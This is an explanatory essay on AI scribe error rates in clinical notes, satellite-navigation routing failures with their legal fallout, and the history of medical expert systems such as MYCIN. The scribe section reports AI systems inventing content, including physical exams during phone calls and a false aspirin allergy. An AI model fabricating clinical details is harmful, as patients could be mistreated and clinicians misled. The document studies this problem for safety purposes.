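In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues asked physicians at the University of California, Davis, to rate draft notes from their own consultations during a 2024 trial. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included and 11.5% contained invented information. Physicians judged that 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected, which would be about one draft a day at twenty consultations a day. The true rate may be higher, because the physicians could report only the errors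 they noticed.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to find the errors without relying on the doctor's memory. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Most of the consultations used actors or simulated patients, and the researchers wrote the rest. They used one AI model to search the notes for possible errors and set aside those it rated unimportant. They then had the same model and one from another company try to refute each remaining error, and used a third model to settle disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. A physician author reviewed 21 of the surviving errors and confirmed 20.

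Many of the inventions filled a gap:

- Two scribes reported physical examinations that had supposedly taken place during telephone calls.
- One scribe gave a patient whose name was inaudible the name "Gemzar", which is a chemotherapy drug.
- After an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, one scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. The patient had chest pain, so a doctor who believed the note might have withheld a useful drug.

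The scribes had no patient records, but a hospital's system would often supply the name and date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

The reported error rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. For a sample of the notes, Fox and colleagues changed only the reviewing model's instructions. Under strict instructions it confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors, and under lenient ones it confirmed 79%. The share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard. When a hospital compares two scribes by their makers' published error rates, the difference may therefore reflect the makers' methods more than the scribes' accuracy.

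Estimates of omissions are closer when studies count affected notes instead of individual errors. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and Taylor and colleagues found them in 18%. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and found omissions in the output of all six.

Human notes have faults too. Fox and colleagues cite one scribe company's study that found invented information in 31% of AI notes and 20% of notes that physicians wrote for the same visits. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes a test of eleven AI scribes on five standard consultations, in which human notes were more thorough, better organised and more useful. But the people who wrote them may have had more time than a doctor has at the end of a clinic.

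### Do doctors catch the errors?

Doctors vary widely in how much they change. In the Davis trial, individual physicians altered an average of anywhere from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words, and 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data had no changes. Physicians may have read those unedited notes and found nothing to fix, since they had no concerns about roughly two-thirds of the drafts they rated. In a British survey, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of family doctors who used scribes said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, while 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less.

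The best evidence on how many errors doctors miss comes from a different task, answering patients' messages. Biro and colleagues gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies and planted errors in some of them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' study, reports that the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

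Doctors may be better at checking a scribe's note because they took part in the conversation, at least if they review it while they still remember what was said. But in Zhou and colleagues' dictation study, half of the physicians' notes waited almost a day or longer for a signature. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) warns that doctors under time pressure review a note less thoroughly when it looks good enough, as a scribe's note nearly always does.

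Sorin and Klang plausibly argue that omissions are especially hard to spot because nothing on the page draws attention to them, but in Biro and colleagues' experiment physicians missed omissions and factual errors at about the same rate. In another study cited by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, even clinicians who could see the original document found only about half of the omissions.

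The weakness in catching omissions is much clearer in software that checks the notes. The companion study tested AI checkers on notes in which the researchers had planted errors. The better of two models flagged 91% of the notes with added or altered facts but only 20% of those with a missing fact, even though the researchers had told it to judge completeness. It wrongly flagged 2% of the clean notes. The researchers sell evaluation tools, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary checkers fall short, but they published their test data and instructions.

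If a doctor signs a note without catching an error, another doctor may copy the error into a later note, or an AI tool may include it in a summary. Each copy makes the error look better established. Sorin and Klang therefore want researchers to track errors through later records instead of stopping at the first draft.

The companies that could fix AI scribes hear about few of the errors. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 467 written comments from physicians about a scribe at a large American hospital system, where 470 physicians had used it in about 50,000 consultations. Wrong drug names, doses and instructions were the largest group of safety complaints. But one physician sent 151 of the comments, and 415 sent none. Many of those 415 may have corrected errors in their notes without reporting them.

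## Satellite navigation and routes that lead drivers astray

A driver on the wrong road usually finds out much sooner than a doctor with a faulty note, because the street name doesn't match or the turning isn't there. The device then works out a new route, and most errors delay the driver by a few minutes. The dangerous errors look like ordinary directions until the car is stuck on a desert track or the lorry is too close to a low bridge to stop.

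### From satellite signal to spoken instruction

A satellite navigation device or phone app, which British drivers call a sat nav, does four jobs:

1. Positioning. The receiver times radio signals from satellites and multiplies each travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Three distances would be enough if its clock were perfect. But a clock that is wrong by a millionth of a second shifts every distance by 300 metres, so the receiver uses a fourth satellite to work out the clock error. Software then moves the position to the nearest road on the map, a step called map matching.
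2. Map data. The map records where each road runs and also its attributes, such as its surface, width, speed limit and the height of any bridge over it.
3. Route choice. The software compares possible routes and picks one.
4. Instructions. The device turns the route into arrows and spoken directions.

Drivers tend to blame "the GPS" for a failure in any of these, although GPS, the American satellite system, does only the first job.

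### Why a bad track can look like a shortcut

To choose a route, the software treats the road network as a set of junctions joined by stretches of road. It estimates the time for each stretch by dividing its length by the speed a driver can expect there. The time for a whole route is the sum

T = l₁/v₁ + l₂/v₂ + … + lₙ/vₙ,

where l is the length of a stretch and v its speed. The fastest route is the one with the smallest T. The software can find it without listing every possible route, using a method that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. It works outwards from the starting point, always moving on to the junction that a driver could reach soonest, until it gets to the destination.

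The method gives the right answer only if the speeds are right. Suppose the paved road to the next town is 40 km long and takes 24 minutes at 100 km/h, while a dirt track to the same town is 20 km long. If the map doesn't record the track's surface and the software assumes 80 km/h, it estimates 15 minutes for the track and chooses it. At a realistic 20 km/h, the track takes an hour. With any assumed speed below 50 km/h, the software would have chosen the paved road, so knowing that the track was unpaved would probably have been enough to avoid the mistake.

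Choosing the fastest route also makes such errors more common in directions than in the map. When the map overstates a road's speed, the road looks like a shortcut and the software sends drivers down it. The software usually leaves out roads whose speeds are understated, which delays drivers by a few minutes at most. A map with very few wrong speeds can therefore produce many bad shortcuts in places with few roads to choose from.

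On 19 November 2023, Google Maps offered drivers returning from Las Vegas a shortcut that turned out to be a dirt track in the Mojave Desert, according to *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026). Google apologised. Heavy traffic makes such a detour more tempting. If traffic on the paved road in the example slowed to 40 km/h, the drive would take an hour, and the track would seem to save 45 minutes.

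Software can also minimise something other than the driver's own time. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) describes an experiment in ten American cities in which Google rerouted a small share of drivers to spread traffic more evenly. Many devices offer a "shortest" route, which ignores speed, as well as a fastest one.

### What 158 incidents had in common

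The most thorough study of serious navigation failures is *Understanding “Death by GPS”* by Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017). No official database of such incidents existed, so they collected news reports, a method borrowed from public health. They searched a news database and found 408 relevant English-language articles published from 2010 onwards. After they removed opinion columns and repeated stories, 158 incidents remained. Two researchers trained in both geography and computing classified each one.

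Fifty-two people died, including two children. The number of fatal incidents is given as 45 in the study's text and 44 in its table. Another 23 incidents caused serious injuries, and the rest led to damage, legal trouble or a long delay. One group of skiers bound for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, ended up 715 km away in a town called Plagne.

Of the incidents, 90 were crashes and 31 left people stranded or stuck. In 57% of the crashes, the vehicle hit something other than another road user, such as a wall or a low bridge, compared with 15% of crashes in a national American sample.

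The researchers could identify a technical cause in 120 incidents:

| Cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect attributes | 64 |
| – surface, width or other physical features | 30 |
| – clearance height | 17 |
| – traffic rules, ferries shown as roads, closures and others | 17 |
| Confusing instructions or display | 18 |
| Unsuitable or unclear route preference | 18 |
| Wrong destination with a similar name | 8 |
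| Place name attached to the wrong spot | 7 |
| Road missing or wrongly drawn | 5 |

Missing or incorrect attributes therefore played a part in 53% of the incidents with a known cause. Roads missing from the map caused few incidents, presumably because the software can't send drivers down a road it doesn't have. Lin and colleagues suspect that mapping companies were adding roads faster than they were recording what the roads were like.

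None of the incidents involved a positioning error, although drivers often complain about these in everyday use. But map matching may have hidden some small discrepancies. In three cases people drove along railway tracks beside a road, and the software had probably moved their position on the screen to the road. It was dark, so they may have trusted the screen more than the view through the windscreen.

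Instructions can also be too simple for the road layout. One device directed a driver to take the first left at a roundabout. The first left was a motorway exit ramp, and the driver died after entering it in the wrong direction.

Distraction, which better map data would not have solved, played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents. In some, drivers were using features they didn't need at that moment, such as zooming in on the map.

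Of the drivers whose home area was known, 78% were from outside the area. One woman who drove into a swamp said that she didn't know the area and "just thought it was okay". The 78% figure doesn't by itself show that visitors are at greater risk, because people also use navigation more when they are away from home. If visitors made 78% of all journeys with a sat nav, their risk per journey would be the same as that of locals. If they made half, it would be about three and a half times as high. The study has no count of journeys, so the difference in risk can't be worked out from it.

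For the same reason, the study gives no accident rate, which would require the total numbers of journeys and incidents. The 158 incidents are only those that a newspaper reported and the search found. News reports favour deaths over minor damage, so the share of fatal incidents may be too high, but some drivers die alone and leave no evidence that a device misled them. Nearly all the reports came from five English-speaking countries, which limits what we can learn from them about India, for example. The list of causes shows what can go wrong, but the percentages may not hold for navigation errors in general. They don't hold for deaths alone either, although Kemp's *On Death by GPS and the Search for a Safer Navigation System* applies the finding about bad map data to "deadly events".

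### Warnings and road signs

The device makers' cheapest response was to show a message at startup telling drivers to pay attention to the road. Lin and colleagues call such blanket warnings ineffective, though they rely on general design advice and did not test the messages on drivers. Their conclusion is still plausible, because drivers see the same message before a trip to the supermarket as before a trip across a desert. A disclaimer on every dictated note has the same weakness. A more useful warning would appear only when the route included a long unpaved stretch, and would mention that stretch.

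Lin and colleagues describe a Canadian couple who chose the "shortest" option and got lost on a little-maintained road in Nevada. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. A note beside that option describing the road might have changed their choice. The researchers also suggest taking account of the weather and the type of vehicle, since a track that is safe for a four-wheel-drive car in summer may trap a saloon after heavy rain.

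From about 2007, councils began to install signs in British villages telling lorry drivers that a lane was unsuitable and that they should not follow their sat navs. Someone who knows the lane chooses a spot where the driver has to decide whether to enter it. The sign works only if the driver trusts it over the sat nav and sees it before turning into the lane, where a lorry may have no room to turn round. Many of the signs are also only advisory, so the police can't fine drivers who ignore them, whereas they can fine drivers who break a legal width or weight limit imposed by a council.

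Good counts of lorries before and after a sign went up are hard to find, so the signs' popularity with councils is weak evidence that they work. Signs certainly don't stop every driver. A woman in Belgium who set out for a nearby railway station ended up in Croatia, after passing traffic signs in several languages.

### Sat navs for lorries

Sat navs made for lorries account for the missing attributes. The driver enters the vehicle's height, width, length and weight, and the software excludes any road with a lower limit. It will not route a lorry 4.6 metres high under a 4.2-metre bridge, for example. This would probably have prevented many of the 17 incidents that involved clearance height.

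Satnavs designed for lorries don't always keep them away from low bridges. The driver may enter the wrong height, or forget to change it after picking up a taller trailer. If the map doesn't record a bridge's height, the software can't determine whether the lorry will fit. Some drivers use an ordinary phone app instead because it is free. Lorries and other tall vehicles still hit British railway bridges well over a thousand times a year. That figure includes drivers who didn't have a lorry satnav, so it doesn't prove that the devices are useless, but their availability has clearly not solved the problem.

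Lin and colleagues suggest that mapping companies consider leaving a road out of the network until they know at least its surface and clearance height. This form of the reject option would make some journeys longer, especially in poor or remote regions where few roads have complete records.

### Corrections from people who know the road

Correcting the map protects every driver who uses it, including those who ignore warnings. In Death Valley, a national park in the Californian desert, rangers asked mapping companies to delete closed and abandoned tracks after visitors got stuck on them. In December 2012, police in Victoria, Australia, warned drivers that Apple's new map put the town of Mildura in a national park about 70 km from its real position. Apple corrected the location within days.

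These corrections worked because the error was clear and the people reporting it had some authority. But each company keeps its own map, so a ranger may have to report the same track to several of them. Older devices also keep the error until their owners update them.

Ordinary residents have had more trouble getting a map changed. In Hickory, North Carolina, a bridge collapsed in 2013 and nobody repaired it. A resident told Google in September 2020 that its map was sending drivers over the bridge, and she reported it again that November. Google confirmed by email that it had received her report and was reviewing it, according to Schoenbaum of the Associated Press. Philip Paxson drove off the bridge and died in September 2022. A year later, SFGATE, a San Francisco news site, checked Google Maps and found it still recommending the route, according to a reprint by Hiru News. The map appeared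 to be fixed by the end of that afternoon.

A map company can't accept every report of a road change immediately, because some are mistaken or malicious. A mapping specialist told the BBC, in remarks quoted by Bored Panda, that the company gives priority to notices from the authorities, and a map operator then checks the change against satellite images, street photographs and official information. This check is sensible when the authorities send notices promptly, but the specialist said India has no system for reporting closures on time.

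Showing an open road as closed can also cause harm. Google Maps did this in September 2026 to the A9, a main road in Scotland. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the app sent drivers down a single-track country road and that residents of three villages could not leave their homes. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) describes days of traffic problems. Hazard reports normally expire if other drivers don't confirm them, but a month later reports in places such as Chicago were staying on the map for hours or days, according to *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026).

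The proof a company needs before closing a road on its map should therefore depend on how much delay the closure would cause. Suppose 20 cars a day use a small bridge and the alternative takes three minutes longer. Closing the bridge on the map for a week while somebody checks a report would add seven hours of driving in total, which is very little compared with even a small chance of a death. Wrongly closing a main road used by 10,000 cars a day, with a 20-minute detour, would add more than 3,000 hours every day. Traffic data could also help with the small bridge. According to the lawsuit over Paxson's death, Google should have noticed that nobody had driven across the bridge since 2013.

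### The driving test and local warnings

Britain also tried to change drivers' habits. Since December 2017, most candidates for the driving test have had to follow a sat nav for part of it. The test includes about 20 minutes of driving without step-by-step directions from the examiner, who provides the sat nav and sets the route. A wrong turning is not a fault unless the candidate does something unsafe.

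That rule teaches a useful habit, since a driver who misses a turning should carry on and let the device find another way. The test also gives learners practice at listening to directions while watching the road, which is relevant to the distraction that Lin and colleagues found. But learners don't have to recognise and reject a bad route, because the examiner's route is good. It is hard to tell whether the change has reduced accidents, because other parts of the test changed on the same day and most drivers had passed an older version.

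In deserts and mountains, local authorities try to reach visitors before they set out. Death Valley's managers warn people that GPS directions to remote places are unreliable and tell them to carry a map. Pujol reports that an Arizona sheriff issued a new warning about Google Maps in the summer of 2026, almost three years after the Mojave detour. Repeated warnings suggest that the danger continues, though nobody knows how many drivers changed their plans after hearing one. Visitors need this advice most, but they are less likely than residents to follow the local news.

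A warning inside the app is more likely to reach drivers. In some Indian cities, Google now gives them a message and a voice alert as they approach stretches that the authorities have identified as prone to accidents. The alerts depend on the authorities' data, so they won't help with a bridge that nobody has reported.

### Who pays when the bridge is missing

Paxson was driving home from his daughter's ninth birthday party on a dark and rainy night. He didn't know the neighbourhood, and the bridge had no barrier or lights. His widow sued Google for negligence in 2023, along with the companies and the man she says were responsible for the bridge or the land around it. Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit.

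The two earlier reports are the strongest part of her case because they show that Google had received a warning. However, Techdirt's *Can Google Be Held Liable For Man Who Died Following Google Maps* (2023) doubts that the facts amount to negligence. It says that Google should have responded better to the reports, but that somebody should also have blocked off the bridge. A barrier would have stopped drivers with or without a sat nav, and would probably have cost much less than checking every road on a world map.

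In an earlier American case, a pedestrian followed Google's walking directions onto a busy road in Utah, where a car hit her. A court ruled in 2011 that Google owed her no duty of care. Nobody had warned Google about that road in advance, so the ruling doesn't settle the Paxson case.

Wasser (2023), in *Can Google Maps be held liable for negligence?*, asks whether navigation counts as a product or a service. The difference matters because people injured by a defective product can often claim without proving that the maker was careless, under a rule called strict liability. In the 1980s American courts treated printed charts for pilots as products. A phone map resembles those charts, but it is free and changes by the minute, which makes it look more like a service.

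In the other prominent case, three men on their way to a wedding in northern India died early on 24 November 2024 when their car fell from an unfinished bridge into the Ramganga River near Bareilly. Floods had reportedly brought down part of the bridge earlier that year. BBC's *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps* notes that local people knew this and stayed away. Police believed the men were following Google Maps. They opened a case against four engineers from the public works department and an unnamed Google Maps official, according to The Week's *PWD Google Maps officials booked in Bareilly bridge death case* (2024). ETV Bharat's *Bareilly Bridge Accident* reports that Google then removed the route and the department blocked the bridge.

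Google's liability under Indian law is unclear. NewsX reports that the information technology law largely protects such platforms unless they fail to update their data after a timely warning. Outlook Business' *Google Maps' Wrong Direction in UP Accident Triggers Accountability Debate* describes a dispute over whether a free app counts as a service under consumer law. If liability does depend on warnings, a resident's report can serve as evidence later even if the company ignores it. The rule could also give companies a reason to make reporting harder.

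As of December 2026, there appear to be no published reports of a judgment or settlement in the Paxson case, or of a trial over the Bareilly deaths. In its terms of service, Google tells users to use their own judgment because directions may be wrong. Neither case has yet shown how much that wording protects the company when it already knew about the danger.

### Does following directions weaken the sense of direction?

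A driver who knows the area can often tell that a route makes no sense. If using a sat nav weakens that knowledge, its errors become harder to catch. Lin and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers who use navigation become less engaged with their surroundings, and an argument that satellite navigation has alienated many Inuit hunters from traditional methods of finding their way.

Kemp, a molecular biologist, describes a 2020 study in which Louisa Dahmani, a researcher at Harvard, asked drivers about their GPS habits and then had them find their way around a virtual environment. The heaviest GPS users drew less informative maps of it and relied more on step-by-step instructions. Because people with a poor sense of direction might simply use GPS more, Dahmani retested 13 of the original 50 drivers three years later. Those who had used GPS more in between showed a steeper decline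 in spatial memory, but with so few people retested, the result is suggestive at best.

Kemp also reports that the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, is quiet when people follow turn-by-turn directions. This shows that they aren't building a mental map at the time, though they may still be able to build one. Borchers writes in *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"* that researchers are still investigating the long-term effects. He mentions the simple advice to switch the device off on the way home.

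The design of the directions may matter as much as how often people use them. Researchers at Microsoft tested an app that plays a repeated sound from the direction of the destination and lets the user choose the streets. The app began as an aid for blind and partially sighted people. According to Kemp, people who used it pointed to landmarks and drew maps more accurately than people who followed ordinary GPS directions. A driver in fast traffic may still want to hear which lane to take.

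Most drivers probably gain from sat navs even if their sense of direction gets somewhat worse. They take fewer wrong turnings and don't have to read a paper map at the wheel, and people who used to avoid unfamiliar places can go there. Lin and colleagues think satellite navigation has probably also saved many lives, for instance by guiding people to emergency help or keeping them from getting lost. No study has weighed these gains against the accidents and the lost skill. A good sense of direction matters least in a city, where a wrong route adds ten minutes and there are plenty of people to ask, but in a desert with no phone signal it may be the driver's only way to check the route.

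## Expert systems and the retreat from machine verdicts in medicine

The researchers who built medical expert systems in the 1970s counted on doctors to judge the programs' advice. They hoped the programs would soon act as consultants on difficult cases, but Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that few, if any, had taken on that role. Some programs had done very well in tests, so poor accuracy explains only part of the failure.

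### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections of the blood and, later, meningitis. Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic for these infections before the laboratory identifies the organism. MYCIN held its medical knowledge in several hundred rules. A simplified rule might read: "If the organism is rod-shaped, Gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test) and able to grow without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*."

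The program used these rules by backward chaining, which means that it started from a goal and looked for the facts it needed:

1. It began with a rule of the form "If there is an organism that requires treatment, then choose the best treatment."
2. To find out whether there was such an organism, it looked for rules whose conclusions identified one, such as the *Bacteroides* rule.
3. The conditions of those rules became new goals. For the *Bacteroides* rule, it had to establish the organism's shape.
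4. If no rule could supply a fact, it asked the doctor.
5. When it had enough evidence, it recommended drugs that covered the likely organisms.

MYCIN's builders chose this method largely because it let the program ask questions that could be answered in one or two words, so it did not have to understand ordinary English. They admit in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of their 1984 book about the project, that a doctor who knew the crucial fact about a patient had to wait until MYCIN asked for it.

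The 0.6 in the rule is a certainty factor, a number that expresses how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. If two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, the combined factor is

x + y × (1 − x).

The second rule raises the total by its own factor times the difference between 1 and the first rule's factor, so factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order of the rules makes no difference. A third rule with a factor of 0.5 would raise the total to 0.9. The total never exceeds 1, however many rules agree.

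The formula treats each rule as separate evidence. If two rules depend on the same observation, it counts that observation twice, and a conclusion that should have a certainty factor of 0.6 gets 0.8. Szolovits and Pauker report in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* that MYCIN's builders had to revise the scheme after it performed badly. Certainty factors are also not probabilities. A factor of 0.8 did not mean that MYCIN was right in 80% of such cases, so nobody could have used it in Chow's rule to decide when the program should refer a case to a specialist.

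This weakness did less harm in MYCIN than it might have elsewhere. Szolovits and Pauker explain that the program recommended treatment for every strongly suspected infection, because leaving a serious infection untreated is usually much more dangerous than giving an unnecessary drug. It could therefore rank two organisms in the wrong order and still choose drugs that killed both.

### A blinded test against specialists

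*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers also included the treatment each patient had received in the comparison.

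Eight outside specialists then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Judges' ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
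| Fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN narrowly came first, with 52 of its 80 ratings acceptable, compared with 50 of 80 for the best specialist. This is good evidence that it matched the specialists on these cases, but weak evidence that it was better. It also used drugs more sparingly than the doctors who had treated the patients. Those doctors had prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed at most one.

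The judges often disagreed with one another, so even the top score was only 65%. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the judges would have done. The other four rated that choice unacceptable because they wanted to add a second drug.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small number. All the patients also had meningitis, which MYCIN's builders had planned for. The test therefore could not show what the program would do with a patient whose illness lay outside the range they had planned for, or whether doctors would notice.

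### Why hospitals never used MYCIN

MYCIN never became part of routine patient care, and its builders blamed practical obstacles more than the quality of its advice. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour to an hour.

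Doctors also saw little need for the advice. The project had found considerable evidence that they often chose the wrong antibiotics, yet most seemed satisfied with their choices. Suppose a consultation takes 45 minutes and catches every error. A doctor who believes that one prescription in 50 is wrong would expect to spend 37.5 hours on consultations for each error found. If one in five is actually wrong, the time is less than four hours, and the doctor may skip consultations that would have been worthwhile.

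The team had other reasons to stop developing MYCIN in 1978. Two of its infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to work on a better design. The team stopped without trying MYCIN on the wards, so the prediction that doctors would reject it was never tested. Within five years its knowledge was badly out of date, because a new group of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections.

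The group's next program, ONCOCIN, dealt with the practical obstacles first. It helped doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic follow experimental chemotherapy plans, and the clinic began using it in May 1981. Doctors already had to fill in a paper form at each visit, so the designers made the screen look like the form. The program worked out a treatment while the doctor entered the data, and the doctor could accept the recommendation or change it. Each session took five to seven minutes and replaced the paperwork, so getting advice added little work.

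### Cases outside the rules

A faster MYCIN would still have been brittle. McCarthy (1984), one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, used this word in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* for programs that are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually fail to detect their own limits. He gave the example of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, for whom MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera first because the diarrhoea, which is more urgent, would go untreated.

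MYCIN had rules about bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but it had no representation of illness or death. Its recommendation of two weeks of tetracycline would not have revealed this gap to the doctor, because it looked like any other prescription. By contrast, if a doctor entered a bacterium missing from MYCIN's list, such as the newly discovered cause of Legionnaires' disease, the program displayed "unrecognized response". This message was unhelpful but safe, because the doctor knew to look elsewhere.

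The difference comes from how rules work. A rule applies whenever its conditions are true, and its author can write conditions only for the complications they think of. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) note in *Expert Systems* that such systems often contain no statement of where their knowledge stops being valid. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the 1984 book, MYCIN's rules also did not distinguish definitions from statistical patterns or causes. A link between crowded housing and meningitis outbreaks may not hold in another city, but the program used it in the same way as the definition of a bacterium, which holds everywhere.

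McCarthy thought a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. That defence is reasonable for a disease as well known as cholera, but weaker for the unusual cases in which a doctor is most likely to want advice.

INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, had a much wider range and tried to diagnose diseases across internal medicine. It matched a patient's findings with stored disease profiles. Each match used three numbers: how often the disease produced the finding, how strongly the finding suggested the disease, and how much the finding needed an explanation. Massive bleeding, for example, needed an explanation more than low back pain did.

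In 1982 Miller, Pople and Myers, three of INTERNIST-1's developers, published a test of the program on 19 difficult cases with 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program missed 18 of the diagnoses, the hospital's doctors missed 15, and the specialists who had discussed the cases missed eight. The developers concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. Among other faults, it could not reason about anatomy or the order in which symptoms appeared. Schwartz and colleagues add that programs of this type could not allow for the way other diseases or earlier treatment change a disease's signs.

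Szolovits and Pauker show why combinations of diseases are difficult for diagnostic programs. If one disease raises the level of a substance in the blood and another lowers it, a patient with both may have a normal level. A program that links each disease to an abnormal level will count the normal result against both. Doctors often create this situation on purpose, since many treatments work by compensating for what a disease does, so the problem affects a large share of patients already being treated.

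Adding a profile for every combination of diseases isn't practical, because 500 diseases form almost 125,000 pairs. Some researchers instead gave programs a model of how diseases cause their symptoms, so that the programs could work out the joint effect. These programs handled complicated cases better, but fully analyzing every case, including the easy ones, was too slow on 1980s computers.

### What explanations could and could not do

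MYCIN's builders expected explanations to persuade doctors to accept the program. When MYCIN asked a question, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. The command HOW showed which rules had led to a conclusion. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (1977) that both experts and people seeking advice would accept a program more readily if it could explain itself.

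In 1980 the Stanford group surveyed doctors who had come to a course on artificial intelligence in medicine, along with a comparison group from the surrounding area. The doctors rated being able to explain its advice as the most important requirement for an advice-giving program. But the survey measured what doctors said they wanted, which may differ from what they would use. MYCIN could already explain its reasoning, and its builders still expected doctors to reject it because it took too long.

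An explanation makes some errors easier to catch. If MYCIN had identified an organism from a contaminated sample, a doctor who saw the rule could have spotted the faulty evidence. An explanation would have helped much less in McCarthy's cholera example. It would have correctly traced the recommendation of tetracycline to the bacterium, and the doctor would have seen nothing wrong with the reasoning, because the error was a missing treatment that no rule in the chain mentioned.

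MYCIN also could not give the reasons behind its rules. William Clancey, who worked on the project, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that justifying a rule requires knowledge of the disease that the rule leaves out. One of his examples was a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can permanently stain developing teeth. A doctor needs to know this to judge when to break the rule, such as when tetracycline is the only drug that will save a child's life.

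### XCON and the cost of upkeep

Expert systems did better in industry. In 1978 Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, and a group at Carnegie Mellon University began work on a program later called XCON. It took a customer's order, added or replaced parts to complete it, and drew diagrams of how the components fitted together. A typical computer had about 90 components, and the first version's database described about 4,000 parts.

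By 1986 XCON was configuring more than 97% of the orders for one of Digital Equipment Corporation's main lines of computers, according to Bobrow and colleagues, who had heard that it repaid its development cost every few months. But the company had nearly cancelled the project three times, partly because the word "expert" led people to expect a system that performed like a specialist from the start, and the early version kept making mistakes.

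Correcting those mistakes took a permanent organisation. Staff sorted each problem report by cause, such as a wrong part description, a wrong rule, a missing rule or an error in the order, and a particular person was responsible for repairs for each cause. XCON grew from about 700 rules to 3,500, and the company spent more than 50 person-years on it. About half of the new rules refined what the program already did, while the rest covered new computers and new tasks, such as planning cable layouts.

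As the number of rules grew, each change became harder to check. Schwartz and colleagues warn that anyone writing a rule must anticipate how it will interact with every other rule. A system with 700 rules has about 245,000 pairs of rules, and one with 3,500 has about 6.1 million. The rules in most pairs never affect each other, but somebody has to find the pairs that do. Upkeep remained expensive, though the company thought it well worth the money.

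XCON's errors were also easier to find than a doctor's, and less harmful. A missing part delays an installation, and the people waiting for it can report exactly what is missing. When a patient gets worse, it is harder to tell why, because the drug may have been wrong or the illness may have been too advanced for the right drug to help. Schwartz and colleagues make a similar point about programs that diagnosed faults in telephone lines, which were useful even though they missed some faults.

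Sometimes changing the equipment was better than maintaining rules for diagnosing its faults. Xerox spent three months on a prototype expert system to help technicians diagnose a troublesome computer disk unit, which had several circuit boards that could fail. During a break in the project, the company replaced the unit with one that had a single board technicians could swap, which left little for the expert system to do.

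### From verdicts to criticism

In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990), two researchers from the INTERNIST-1 project, criticised the role that early systems had given to doctors. Under the Greek Oracle model, a doctor supplies the facts about a patient, waits passively while the program works, and receives a verdict. The doctor's own knowledge of the patient plays little part until the end, when the doctor can only accept or reject the answer. Miller and Masarie thought this role was one reason the systems were poorly accepted.

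The criticism is more credible because the critics were describing their own earlier attitudes. However, it rests on experience, not on a trial comparing the two approaches, and they had a successor to recommend, Quick Medical Reference. The oracle model was probably not the only obstacle. Szolovits and Pauker suggest the greatest one may have been the lack of patient records that programs could read, which meant doctors had to retype the same information for each program, whatever form the advice took.

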